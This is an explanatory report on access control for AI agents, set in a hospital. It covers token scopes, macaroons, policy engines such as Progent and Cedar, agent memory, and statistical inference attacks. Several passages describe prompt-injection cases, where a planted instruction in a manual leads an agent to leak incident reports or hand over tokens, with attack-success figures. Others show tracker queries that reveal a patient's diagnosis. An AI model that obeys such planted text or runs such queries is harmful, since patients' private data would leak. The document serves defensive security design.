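| Follow the protocol's authorization rules, if supporting authorization over HTTP | SHOULD |
| Put access controls on sensitive resources | SHOULD |
| Check permissions before an operation | SHOULD |
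| Vary the list with the caller's authorization | MAY |
| Validate every resource URI | MUST |
| Name the target server when requesting a token (clients) | MUST |
| Reject tokens issued for other servers | MUST |
| Issue short-lived access tokens (authorization servers) | SHOULD |

A server with no login can therefore conform to the protocol. This makes some sense because many of these servers are small programs on the user's own computer that take their credentials from their environment. But the hospital can't treat "supports the Model Context Protocol" as evidence that a supplier's server checks anything.

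The rules about tokens meant for other servers are much firmer. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server from passing the agent's token on to another service. If the hospital's sensor server needs data from a weather service, it must get a separate token for that service. Otherwise the weather service's logs might show the agent as the caller, and the sensor server's own limits would be easy to bypass.

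### Watching a resource without reading it

Subscriptions in the Model Context Protocol work differently from those in MQTT or Zenoh. The protocol's *Subscriptions* specification has the agent send a `subscriptions/listen` request that names individual URIs, with no wildcards. The server acknowledges the parts of the request it will honour, then sends a notification whenever one of those resources changes. The notification contains the URI but not the new value, so the agent has to read the resource again, and the server can check that read.

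This avoids the worst problem with broker subscriptions, where the data itself keeps arriving after the hospital withdraws permission. The notifications can still leak information. The Model Context Protocol's official *Subscriptions* guide for Python developers warns that its software lets any caller watch any URI by default, even one the caller can't read. In the hospital, the agent could learn the minute a doctor changed p81's diagnosis. Several changes in an hour would suggest that something had gone wrong.

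The guide recommends checking permission before the server accepts the subscription. The check should use the same access function as reads, and a refusal shouldn't name the forbidden URI, because that would confirm which URIs the server protects. The decision then applies for as long as the stream is open. If the agent's token expires at 14:10, a stream the agent opened at 14:09 stays open until someone closes the connection.

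The Python software treats each URI as an exact string, but the protocol permits a server to report changes to items below a watched URI. On another server, a subscription to `hospital://north/ward3` could therefore reveal changes in the patients' branch. The hospital should test whether its server reports such changes before it approves a subscription to any URI with items below it.

### How permissions pile up

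When an agent's token lacks a scope, the server should refuse the request and state which scope is missing. The client can then ask for more, in what the Model Context Protocol calls the step-up flow:

1. The client reads the missing scopes from the error.
2. It combines them with the scopes it has requested before.
3. It asks the authorization server for a new token that covers the whole set, and the user may have to approve it.
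4. It retries the original request, at most a few times.

If Sₖ is the set of scopes requested so far and Cₖ is the set in the latest error, the next request is for Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ∪ Cₖ. The set can grow but never shrink. A contractor's day might go like this:

| Time | Task | Missing scope | Scopes in the new token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Check room 12 | `temperature:read` | `temperature:read` |
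| 11:00 | File a repair ticket | `tickets:write` | `temperature:read`, `tickets:write` |
| 14:00 | Find an old boiler report | `files:read` | `temperature:read`, `tickets:write`, `files:read` |

At 15:00 the agent opens a manual that contains a hidden instruction to copy incident reports into a ticket that the boiler supplier can read. The agent's permissions now allow every step, although the contractor approved them for three unrelated jobs.

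The client requests the union because servers list only the scopes that the current request needs. If the client requested those alone, its new token would lose the old permissions and the next temperature reading would fail. The union also saves servers from having to keep track of what each client already has. This design works well for a person who wants fewer pop-ups, but it's a poor fit for an agent that moves between tasks and reads untrusted text.

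An agent's initial permissions can also be too broad. If the server's first error doesn't specify a scope, the client should request every scope the server advertises. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes it needs, so the authorization server and the user should decide. It also lists advertising every possible scope as a common mistake, so the safety of this fallback depends on how carefully the server's developers choose which scopes to advertise.

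Step 2 could also lead a client to ask again for scopes the user refused, because it refers to scopes the client has requested, whether or not the user granted them. If the contractor refuses `tickets:write` at 11:00, a client that follows the step literally will ask for it again at 14:00. The best-practice guidance tells clients to remember recent refusals, which should reduce these repeat requests.

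The hospital's best remedy is to give each task a new token and discard it when the task ends. Keeping several narrow tokens wouldn't help, since the agent could use any of them. The hospital also has to discard the refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent can exchange for new access tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that a client can ask for fewer permissions when it refreshes, but the user's original approval stays the same, so an agent that narrows its access can widen it again later.

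### Tokens that can only get narrower

Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, are tokens that a program can narrow before handing them to another program. Anyone who holds a macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, but can't remove one. The method relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code that can't be used to work out the key.

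The server keeps a secret key K and creates a token with an identifier, id. It computes

σ₀ = HMAC(K, id)

and, for each caveat cᵢ,

σᵢ = HMAC(σᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, all the caveats and only the last code, σₙ. To add a caveat, the holder computes the next code using σₙ as the key, then replaces σₙ with that code. To remove the last caveat, the holder would need σₙ₋₁, which isn't in the token. When the server receives the token, it recomputes the chain from K, compares the final code with the one in the token, and checks that every caveat holds. The scope is the original permission intersected with every caveat, so adding a caveat can never widen it.

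Every server that checks a macaroon this way needs K, and a server with K can also create new macaroons. Biscuit, a newer format, uses public-key signatures instead, so servers can check a Biscuit with the public key but can't issue one with it. Its restrictions are short statements in a logic language, which different programs can evaluate the same way, whereas macaroon caveats are plain text that each service interprets for itself.

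### Handing a sub-agent one room for ten minutes

Suppose the maintenance agent has a macaroon with these caveats:

- the operation is `read`
- the key matches `north/ward3/room$*/temperature`
- the time is before 17:00

At 14:00 the agent starts a sub-agent to watch room 12 while a heating valve closes. The agent adds the restrictions `key = north/ward3/room12/temperature` and `time < 14:10`, computes the new code and gives the result to the sub-agent. The agent doesn't need to contact the authorization server.

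| What the sub-agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Reads room 12 at 14:04 | Allowed, since every caveat holds |
| Reads room 14 at 14:05 | Refused by the new key caveat |
| Deletes the new caveats and reads room 14 | Refused, because the code no longer fits |
| Adds `time < 18:00` and reads room 12 at 14:11 | Refused, because `time < 14:10` still applies |

The sub-agent can also pass its token to a third program, which could then read room 12 until 14:10. The scheme depends on the agent adding the caveats, and a hidden instruction in a manual could cause the model to hand over its original token instead. The ordinary code that starts sub-agents should therefore add the caveats, and the model should never handle tokens.

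The hospital could get a similar result with token exchange. The maintenance agent would ask the authorization server for a token that covers room 12 and expires in ten minutes. The token's `act` claim would name the sub-agent, with the maintenance agent nested inside it as an earlier actor, which is also useful for the audit record. But Jones and colleagues forbid servers to use earlier actors in access decisions. For the maintenance agent's limits to apply to the sub-agent, the authorization server has to write them into the new token's permissions.

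Exchange requires an extra network request for each sub-agent, and no sub-agent can start while the authorization server is down. But it also lets the hospital know that each sub-agent exists and refuse it. This seems worthwhile when an agent starts a few sub-agents a day near clinical data, but Macaroons or Biscuits are more attractive if it starts hundreds an hour.

### Ending access early

If a server checks tokens without contacting the authorization server, a token works until it expires, even if the contractor is dismissed first. With a one-hour token, the contractor could keep access for up to an hour after dismissal, or half an hour on average if the dismissal comes at a random point in the token's life. A ten-minute token reduces the maximum to ten minutes and the average to five. The server could instead check each token with the authorization server as it arrives. Withdrawing access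 would then take effect at once, but every temperature reading would also depend on the authorization server.

Token exchange makes this harder because the old and new tokens aren't closely linked. According to Jones and colleagues, revoking the original doesn't revoke tokens that came from it unless the implementation adds that feature. A new token can also outlive the one it came from. The authorization server should therefore set

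new expiry = min(expiry of the user's token, now + ten minutes)

Jones and colleagues use a one-minute token in one of their examples, which is enough for a single request to another server.

A macaroon can't last longer than the one it was derived from, because the original time caveat still applies. The server can revoke a macaroon early by refusing its identifier, which also stops every token derived from it. Biscuit gives each added block of restrictions its own revocation identifier, so the hospital could cancel the sub-agent's token and leave the maintenance agent's working. Tokens with fewer permissions are also easier to revoke. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, revoking a single token that carries every permission interrupts all the work that depends on it, which gives administrators a reason to hesitate.

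### What the standards bodies have settled

The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, approved token exchange, resource indicators and rich authorization requests before agents were common. The Model Context Protocol builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes the July changes as refinements of established OAuth mechanisms.

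Work on agents specifically is less advanced. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that existing standards have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token, and proposes one. It is an individual draft, which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The April version expires on 1 November 2026 unless a newer one replaces it. NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on agent identity and authorization and asked for comments on a possible demonstration project.

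The gap could cause an unnoticed failure in the hospital. A server whose developers didn't know about the `act` claim will probably ignore it and read only `sub`, so it will treat the agent's delegated token as the contractor's own login. An administrator can test for this by removing the agent's permission to read temperatures, leaving the contractor's in place, and having the agent request room 12's temperature on the contractor's behalf. If the server returns the reading, it isn't applying the agent's limits.

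## Where should the check sit when an agent uses many sources?

If a sensor server doesn't enforce the agent's own limits, the hospital can fix the server or enforce them somewhere else. The software that runs the agent could check each tool call before sending it. A gateway between the agent and its sources could check each request. Or each source (the Zenoh router, the database and the manual search) could check the requests it receives.

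| Where the check runs | Information it can use | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the agent | The user's task, the tool, its arguments and where they came from | Other programs with the same credentials, and tools that the developer didn't connect to the check | Code in every agent |
| Gateway | Requests and answers of every agent that connects through it | Direct connections to a source | An extra network step, and a single component whose failure stops every agent |
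| Source | The data itself and every client's requests | Copies of the data elsewhere | Separate rules for each source |

The source is the safest place for a permanent limit such as "no diagnoses", because every request for the original data reaches it, whichever program sends the request. But a source usually has no information about the task. If the contractor's ticket is about room 12 and the agent requests room 14, the router can't detect the mismatch unless the agent's token names the room. The software that runs the agent already has the ticket, so it is a better place for limits that change with each task.

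### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with a framework, a library that runs the model's tool calls. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. Mellafe Zuvic found that all three frameworks control which tools an agent has but don't check argument values by default, a finding Shah and Kathrotia (2026) cite in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*.

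LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments, in some cases after checking the arguments' types. If the hospital gives its agent a tool called `read_key`, the framework checks at most that the tool exists and that its argument is a string, so `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis` passes whether or not the agent is allowed to read it. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and a restricted payment key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount and customer the model supplies.

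Mellafe Zuvic tested this with a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call against a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, compared the account with an approved list and refused the same call. This is one independent researcher's audit of particular versions. Somebody has to add such a check, and developers can do so in all three products.

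Ordinary code can also get such a check wrong. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as larger than a limit.

The choice of model also affects how many forbidden actions the check has to stop. In Mellafe Zuvic's related tests, planted instructions led 12 cheaper models to attempt a forbidden action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. A hospital might well pick one of the cheaper models for routine maintenance.

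Checking values against a fixed list can miss an allowed value that came from the wrong source. *ToolFence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill. A malicious message from another source supplies a different account, and the agent passes it to the expected payment tool. *ToolFence* therefore also checks which source a value came from. In the hospital, a manual might tell the agent to read room 14 instead of the ticket's room 12. Both keys are valid, and only software that tracks the agent's inputs can detect that the "14" came from the manual.

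### How Progent limits tool calls

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a check on tool names and arguments between an agent and its tools. For the ticket about room 12, the rules might look like this, in a simplified form of Progent's notation:

```
allow  read_key        when { key match "^north/ward3/room12/[a-z]+$" }
allow  search_manuals  when { true }
forbid read_key        when { key match "/patients/" }
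```

For each call, Progent goes through these steps:

1. It finds the rules for that tool.
2. If the condition of any `forbid` rule is true, it blocks the call.
3. Otherwise, if the condition of any `allow` rule is true, it runs the call unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

This decision does not involve a language model. When Progent blocks a call, it normally returns an error with the reason, so the agent can try something else. Progent compares the key as text, so the `forbid` rule alone would miss a request for `north/ward3/**`, but that request fails at step 4.

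Writing rules for every ticket by hand would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted. The rules may need to change as the agent learns more. After each tool call, the model decides, without seeing the result, whether the rules might need an update. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new set of rules.

Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An SMT solver, the kind of program Blockaid uses, checks whether the new policy P′ satisfies

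A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

If P′ allows no new calls, it takes effect at once. Otherwise, someone has to approve it. For example, if the agent learns that the boiler is a B200, Progent can narrow the manual search to that model without asking for approval. But if the agent finds that one valve heats both room 12 and room 14, it needs approval to read room 14's data. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whereas the Model Context Protocol's step-up flow only adds permissions.

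Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the emails, files and web pages an agent reads. The agent and the policy writer both used GPT-4o, a fairly old model.

| Set-up on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updated rules, with every widening approved automatically | 1.0% |
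| Updated rules, with a person reviewing the first policy and every widening | 0% |

Most of the protection came from rules that the model wrote before it read any untrusted text. The headline figure of 1.0% comes from a set-up that approved every request for more access, so the approval step contributed nothing to it. Refusing every such request was slightly more secure. Only 6% of updates widened access, so asking a person to approve them would have caused few interruptions. On ASB, another benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools with names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules reduced attack success to 0% here too.

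The results provide less evidence about limits on reading, because a fixed rule in the AgentDojo tests gave the agent all the non-sensitive, read-only tools it commonly uses to gather information, whatever the task. The benchmark therefore mostly measured whether Progent stopped harmful actions such as payments and emails. A hospital that wants to confine the agent to room 12 would need to test that separately.

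Fixed rules take priority over the rules for a task. If a fixed rule allows access to every room's temperature, the rules for a ticket can't limit the agent to room 12. It is better to use fixed rules for prohibitions and grant permissions through the rules for each task.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on complete and correct policies, and that Progent checks only tool calls. The agent could therefore still repeat the ward counts in its reply to the contractor.

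### Moving the check to a gateway

Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a separate proxy. The proxy needs no changes to the agent's code, since the user only changes the addresses that the agent connects to. But Shi and colleagues warn that the proxy can't check tools built into the agent. An agent with a built-in command line could contact a database directly, without the request passing through the proxy.

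The hospital can prevent this by blocking direct network connections and keeping the sources' credentials in the gateway, where the agent can't reach them. Anyone who breaks into the gateway then gets the credentials for every source. The gateway also needs code for each source's protocol. For example, a gateway that handles Model Context Protocol calls won't filter a Zenoh subscription unless someone adds support for Zenoh.

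A gateway can apply the same limit to ten agents without separate code for each. It can also remove fields from answers, as Redpanda's does. But it has only the information the agents send it, so a limit tied to a task still depends on a token or ticket number that the gateway can verify.

### One rule for three sources

The hospital could also write its rules once and have every enforcement point consult them. A policy decision service receives the principal, the operation and the resource, and returns "allow" or "deny". Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, works this way, as does Open Policy Agent, whose language is Rego. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cedar* that access rules inside application code are hard to write correctly, to audit and to change.

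This Cedar rule covers the router, the database and the manuals:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Category::"building"
);
```

In Cedar, `in` covers everything that belongs to the category, directly or through a smaller group. Cedar denies requests by default, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`.

None of the three sources uses the names in this rule, so the hospital has to translate:

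| Source | Its name for the agent | Its name for the data | Common category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | `agent.maintenance.example` | `north/ward3/room12/temperature` | `building` |
| Router | `agent.maintenance.example` | `north/ward3/patients/p81/diagnosis` | `clinical` |
| Database | `maintenance_agent` | the view `ward_counts` | `building` |
| Database | `maintenance_agent` | the table `admissions` | `clinical` |
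| Manual search | `maintenance-agent` | `manuals/boilers/b200.pdf` | `building` |

All three names for the agent become `Agent::"maintenance"`. When the agent requests room 12's temperature, the enforcement point looks up the key's category, sends the request to Cedar under the common names, and returns the reading if Cedar allows the request.

Cedar only makes the decision, and according to its guide, the application has to request that decision and enforce it. Zenoh reads its rules from a file, so the hospital would have to generate that file from the shared rules or put a gateway in front of the router. The database can use Cedar to check access to `ward_counts` as a whole but would still need its own row policies to hide part of a table. If the decision service is down, every source that depends on it has to refuse requests.

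Speed is unlikely to be a problem. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three example applications, but either would add little to the seconds an agent waits for its language model. Cedar's ability to compare two versions of a policy is probably more useful. In one of their examples, an edit meant to stop interns from creating task lists also stopped them from seeing the lists they owned. The comparison found a specific request that the old rules allowed and the new ones refused.

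### When a mapping error becomes an access error

Comparing policies won't find a mistake in the shared table of names. If someone files everything under `north/ward3/**` as `building`, Cedar will apply the rule correctly and let every principal with access to `building` read p81's diagnosis. A shared table is easier to repair than three separate sets of rules, but one bad line in it does more damage.

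A subscription's pattern may cover several categories. A program that checks only the start of `north/ward3/**` might classify it as `building`, so the enforcement point should apply the inclusion test before it assigns a category.

Wildcards can also change meaning in translation between Zenoh and Cedar. Cedar's `like` operator compares text with a pattern, according to *Operators and functions to use in Cedar* in Cedar's documentation. The asterisk wildcard can stand for any run of characters, including slashes. The pattern `north/*/temperature` therefore matches `north/ward3/patients/p81/temperature` in Cedar but not in Zenoh.

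A missing label can switch off a prohibition. Suppose the hospital adds this safeguard:

```
forbid (principal == Agent::"maintenance", action, resource)
when { resource.identifies_patient };
```

The manual search also covers repair reports, and one about a failed heart monitor names p81. If the mapping omits the `identifies_patient` label for that report, Cedar can't evaluate the condition in the `forbid` rule. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error. The `permit` for building data still applies, so the agent gets the report.

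The hospital can avoid this by putting the condition in the permission:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"maintenance",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource in Category::"building"
)
when { resource.identifies_patient == false };
```

If the label is missing, Cedar now ignores the permission and refuses the request. Cedar's validator checks rules against a description of the expected labels, but this helps only if the sources supply the labels.

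Some mapping errors don't change the answer at first. *VirtualSet* (Zhang, 2026) describes software that approves a purchase because the supplier has a valid certificate. The company moves its certificates to a new table, but a query still uses the old one. The query may return the same purchase as before, in which case comparing answers won't reveal the error. Zhang studies approvals for actions, but the hospital could have the same problem with reads. If the mapping uses an old register to decide which rooms are offices, it will work until an office becomes a treatment room. Administrators should check where each label comes from as well as whether today's results look right.

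### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

Categories work well when a whole type of data has the same rule. Documents are often harder, because each one has its own readers. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe the system that stores these permissions for Google's Drive, Photos, YouTube and other services. Zanzibar records permissions as relationships between objects and users:

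`group:contractors#member@7`

`folder:ward3_repairs#viewer@group:contractors#member`

User 7 is a member of the contractors' group, and members of that group can view the folder of ward 3 repairs. A general rule can let anyone who can view a folder view the documents in it. Zanzibar decides whether user 7 may open a boiler report by following the links from the report to the folder, the group and the user. When the contractor leaves, the hospital deletes one membership and doesn't have to edit any document's permissions. Zanzibar stores these relationships. Cedar can express similar ones, but the application has to supply them with the request.

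At Google, Zanzibar held more than two trillion of these relationships and answered over ten million requests a second. Half of its ordinary permission checks took about 3 milliseconds or less at peak, and 99.9% finished within 93 milliseconds. To achieve this, Google keeps copies of the permissions in data centres around the world. Those copies can be slightly out of date, which creates what Pang and colleagues call the "new enemy" problem.

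Suppose that at 10:00 the hospital revokes the contractor's permission to read an incident report, and at 10:01 a nurse adds p81's name to it. If the contractor's agent opens the report at 10:02 and the server checks a copy of the permissions from 09:59, the agent gets the name, even though the contractor never had permission to read that version. The hospital might also revoke the contractor's access to a folder and then move new reports into it. A server that applies those changes in the wrong order could expose the new reports.

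Zanzibar prevents this with consistency tokens, which Google calls zookies:

1. When the nurse saves the change, the document service asks Zanzibar whether the nurse may edit the report. Zanzibar uses its latest permissions for this check.
2. Zanzibar returns a token that contains a timestamp, T.
3. The service stores the token with the new version of the report.
4. When anyone opens that version, the service sends the token back, and Zanzibar checks permissions from time T or later.

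The hospital removed the contractor before T, so the check has to include the removal. Zanzibar can still use a nearby copy of the permissions if it is recent enough. This works because Google's database gives changes timestamps that match the order they happened, even across data centres.

The token guarantees that the permissions are at least as new as the document, but not that they are current. If nobody edits the report after 10:00, its old token allows a check against older permissions, and the contractor may be able to read the old version for a little longer. A service that needs the removal to apply immediately can send a newer token. Every source also has to store a token with each version of its data, which the hospital's router and database wouldn't do without extra software.

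### When a copy leaves its rules behind

Each of these checks protects data in a particular place. If the agent exports `ward_counts` to a spreadsheet on a shared drive, the database's rules don't apply to the spreadsheet. Even after the hospital withdraws the agent's access, anyone who can open the drive can still read the exported counts. The hospital can restrict the folder and delete exports after a day, but it can't recall a file that someone has already emailed.

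Search indexes are copies too, and their permission labels can go out of date. Zanzibar lets a search service request a list of everyone who can read a document and then receive a stream of later changes, which keeps the labels more current. The service can still recheck permissions before it returns results, but according to Pang and colleagues, a single search often requires tens to hundreds of checks.

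A cache stores answers for reuse. Suppose the facilities manager asks how full ward 3 is, and the agent's software saves the answer under the text of the question. When the contractor asks the same question, the software returns the saved count without querying the database, which skips any access check there. The software should store each answer under the user, the agent and the version of the rules as well as the question. The cache will then save less work, because fewer requests will match a saved answer.

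An agent's memory is harder to control, because the model rewrites what it stores. After a week on ward 3, an agent might save "Avoid drilling near room 12 on Thursdays, because p81 is recovering from surgery." That sentence combines a maintenance schedule with clinical information, and it has no key, table or document name for a rule to match. Shah and Kathrotia report that when agents condensed their memories, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model kept a claim but lost the limits on how far to trust it. The experiment did not test secrecy, but restrictions on who may read a fact could easily disappear the same way.

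One remedy is to store each memory's sources and check them when the agent recalls it. If the sentence about room 12 came partly from `admissions`, the software should withhold it from anyone who can't read `admissions`. Shah and Kathrotia describe a system that does this for database columns. The check added less than 14 microseconds, but the system had to record 75% to 90% of the links between memories and their sources before it blocked the leaks in its tests. The software should therefore refuse a memory with no recorded source.

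A strict version of this rule can make memory much less useful. If a summary of 50 repair jobs includes one patient's name, the whole summary becomes clinical data. Separate summaries for building and clinical data avoid some of this, as long as the software separates the data before the model summarizes it. Labels that follow data through a task use the same idea while the agent is still working.

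Deleting a memory may also leave a copy on the server that runs the model. These servers often keep the results of processing earlier text to avoid processing it again for each reply. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which software removed part of a conversation but the server kept those results. The removed text still changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. Clearing and rebuilding the stored results fixed all of these cases, but the server had to process the remaining text again.

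It would be simpler for the maintenance agent to remember where to find a fact than to remember the fact itself. It could save "check `ward_counts` before scheduling drilling" and run the query each time, so the database would apply its current rules. The agent would be slower and couldn't plan the work when the database is down. It also couldn't look up last month's occupancy unless the hospital keeps that history in a source with its own access rules.

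## How can permitted queries add up to forbidden data?

Suppose the hospital has all these checks in place, so every source tests every request and the agent's token covers only the current task. The agent can still use two permitted queries to learn a diagnosis it isn't allowed to read.

Say the agent plans work on the ventilation, which depends on how many patients have tuberculosis. The hospital adds a room column to `admissions` and lets the agent filter its counts by ward, room and diagnosis. To protect individual patients, the database refuses any count below 5. The agent sends these queries:

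```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions
WHERE ward = 'ward3' AND diagnosis = 'tuberculosis';

SELECT COUNT(*) FROM admissions
WHERE ward = 'ward3' AND diagnosis = 'tuberculosis'
  AND room <> 'room12';
```

The database returns 6 and then 5. Room 12 is a single room, so its patient has tuberculosis. A direct query with `room = 'room12'` would have produced a count of 1, which the database blocks. If both answers had been 6, the agent would have learned that the patient doesn't have tuberculosis, which is also clinical data.

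Removing the room filter blocks this pair of queries, but the same subtraction still works on counts taken at different times. If the ward's count is 6 in the morning and 5 after lunch, and the occupancy sensors show that only room 12 changed in between, the difference isolates room 12.

Composition means combining the answers to several permitted requests, and inference means deriving a protected fact from answers that don't state it. Access rules handle both badly because they are applied to each request separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) pointed out that even the more sophisticated access controls of its day, which tracked where data came from, kept no record of what had already been released. Denning and Denning's *Data Security* therefore treats inference controls as a separate kind of safeguard from access controls.

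### Why a higher minimum doesn't help

The hospital might raise the minimum from 5 to 10. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) uses an invented college with 12 employees to show why this fails. One employee, Dodd, is the only female professor of computer science, and the questioner wants to learn her salary.

A minimum on the number of people a query covers needs a matching maximum. Otherwise the questioner can ask for the total salary of all 12 employees ($194,000) and then the total for everyone except female computer science professors ($179,000). The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. So if a database holds n records and refuses queries that cover fewer than k of them, it also has to refuse queries that cover more than n − k. With k = 2, the college's database answers only queries that cover 2 to 10 people.

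The questioner can still get the salary with four permitted queries:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Women who are not computer science professors | 4 | $75,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $15,000 |

The second group is called an individual tracker, and Denning and colleagues credit the method to Jan Schlorer. In the hospital example, the tracker is the group of tuberculosis patients outside room 12. If ward 3 had only two such patients, the agent could enlarge the groups by asking about wards 3 and 4 together, and counts of 12 and 11 would still differ by one.

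An individual tracker works for one person. A general tracker works for everyone in the database, and it can be any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members. Let q(G) be the count or total for a group G, and let C be a group too small to ask about. Then

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(everyone)

The first two groups on the right cover everyone once and the members of C a second time, so subtracting the total for everyone leaves C. The database won't return the total for everyone, but the questioner can get it by adding q(T) and q(not T). In the college, the seven men can serve as T:

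| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, plus female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, plus female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The formula gives 8 + 5 − 12 = 1 person and $119,000 + $90,000 − $194,000 = $15,000. The same T works for any other small group, and the questioner can choose it without prior information about anyone.

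General trackers can exist whenever k is at most n/4. If a hospital with 400 patients (n = 400) refused every count below 100 or above 300 (k = 100), any group of exactly 200 patients would still be a general tracker. A related method that uses two groups works for k up to n/3, and above that individual trackers usually still exist. Denning and colleagues conclude that limits this severe would ruin the statistics without securing the records.

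Trackers are also easy to find. In a medical database that Schlorer studied, ten or fewer characteristics singled out 98 of 100 randomly chosen patients. Someone who knows ten such facts about a patient can find an individual tracker within 2¹⁰ = 1,024 queries. Few people in 1979 would have had the patience to run that many queries, but an agent could probably run them in minutes.

The method depends on a description that fits only one person. If room 12 had two beds and the counts differed by one, the agent would learn only that one of the two patients has tuberculosis. But such descriptions are easy to write for a useful database, because varied records are both more interesting to study and easier to tell apart. Restricting the query language doesn't look promising, since a questioner can rebuild complicated groups by adding and subtracting simple ones. Denning and Schlorer describe the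 general problem in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, writing that innocuous-looking statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them.

### Rebuilding a table from inexact counts

Trackers rely on exact subtraction, so the database could defend against them by returning slightly wrong counts. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies how wrong the counts have to be to protect privacy. It treats the database as a list of n secret bits, one per person, and lets the questioner ask how many people in a chosen group have a 1. In the hospital database, a 1 could mean that a patient has tuberculosis.

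Suppose every answer is within E of the truth, and the questioner already has each patient's ward, age and admission date. The attack collects many answers and then looks for any list of secrets that fits them all. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020), in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, give a short proof that if the questioner asks about every possible group, a list that fits is wrong about at most 4E people:

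1. Suppose the list is wrong about more than 4E people. It must then be wrong in the same direction about more than 2E of them. Say it marks more than 2E tuberculosis patients as healthy.
2. The questioner asked about every group, including exactly those patients. Their true count is more than 2E, but their count on the list is 0.
3. The true count and the list's count are both within E of the database's answer, so they can't differ by more than 2E. This is a contradiction.

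With 400 patients and answers that are off by at most 20 (5% of the patients), the questioner gets at least 320 patients right. However, the attack needs 2⁴⁰⁰ queries, which no agent could send.

Dinur and Nissim's other attack is practical because it needs only a number of queries proportional to n, about randomly chosen groups, and uses linear programming, a fast standard method, to find a list that fits the answers. It gets at most a constant times E² people wrong, so it works when E is well below √n, which is 20 for 400 patients. If answers are off by at most 2, the limit on mistakes is 4 times the constant, but if they are off by as much as 20, it is 400 times the constant, which is too high to be useful.

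The 80% success rate is less worrying when the diagnosis is rare. If 20 of the 400 patients have tuberculosis, a database could return 0 for every query and never be off by more than 20, or 5% of the patients. The questioner would learn nothing, yet could get 95% of patients right by guessing that nobody has the disease. An error of 5% therefore protects a rare diagnosis much better than a common one.

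Even errors above √n don't guarantee privacy. The hospital could pick half its patients at random, answer every query from that half and double the results. Nobody could rebuild most of the table, but the answers could reveal everything about the patients in the chosen half.

The questions don't have to single anyone out. Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues describe attacks that use ordinary counts, such as the number of people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. The hospital's equivalent would be counts by ward, age band and week of admission. A fixed table like `ward_counts` is much easier to protect because it puts each patient in exactly one group, and the attack needs many overlapping groups.

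These attacks have worked in practice. Researchers recovered data from Diffix, a commercial system designed to stop reconstruction with less noise than the theory calls for. In 2018 the US Census Bureau carried out a much larger demonstration, which led it to adopt formal noise guarantees for its 2020 data.

### Joining sources that don't name the patient

Inside one database, an administrator can at least see all the columns that a questioner might combine. An agent's other sources belong to different departments. Suppose the maintenance agent may read these three entries for its work:

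| Source | Entry | People it could describe |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancy sensor | Someone has been in room 12 since 02:10 on Tuesday | Any patient |
| Maintenance ticket | "Fit a blind to room 12's door, patient works on this ward and wants privacy" | 40 staff on ward 3 |
| Staff rota | Six people across the hospital have missed every shift since Tuesday | Six staff |

Only one of the six absentees, a nurse called Lee, works on ward 3. Names appear only in the rota, which doesn't mention room 12. Combined with the other two sources, which describe the room, the rota suggests that Lee is the patient. The two tuberculosis counts then reveal the diagnosis.

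If source i narrows the possible people to a set Cᵢ, all the sources together narrow them to C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ. This intersection can contain just one person even when each set is large. Removing names from the tickets wouldn't help, because the room number and time connect the entries. The department that owns the rota can't judge the risk alone, because the risk depends on what is in that week's tickets.

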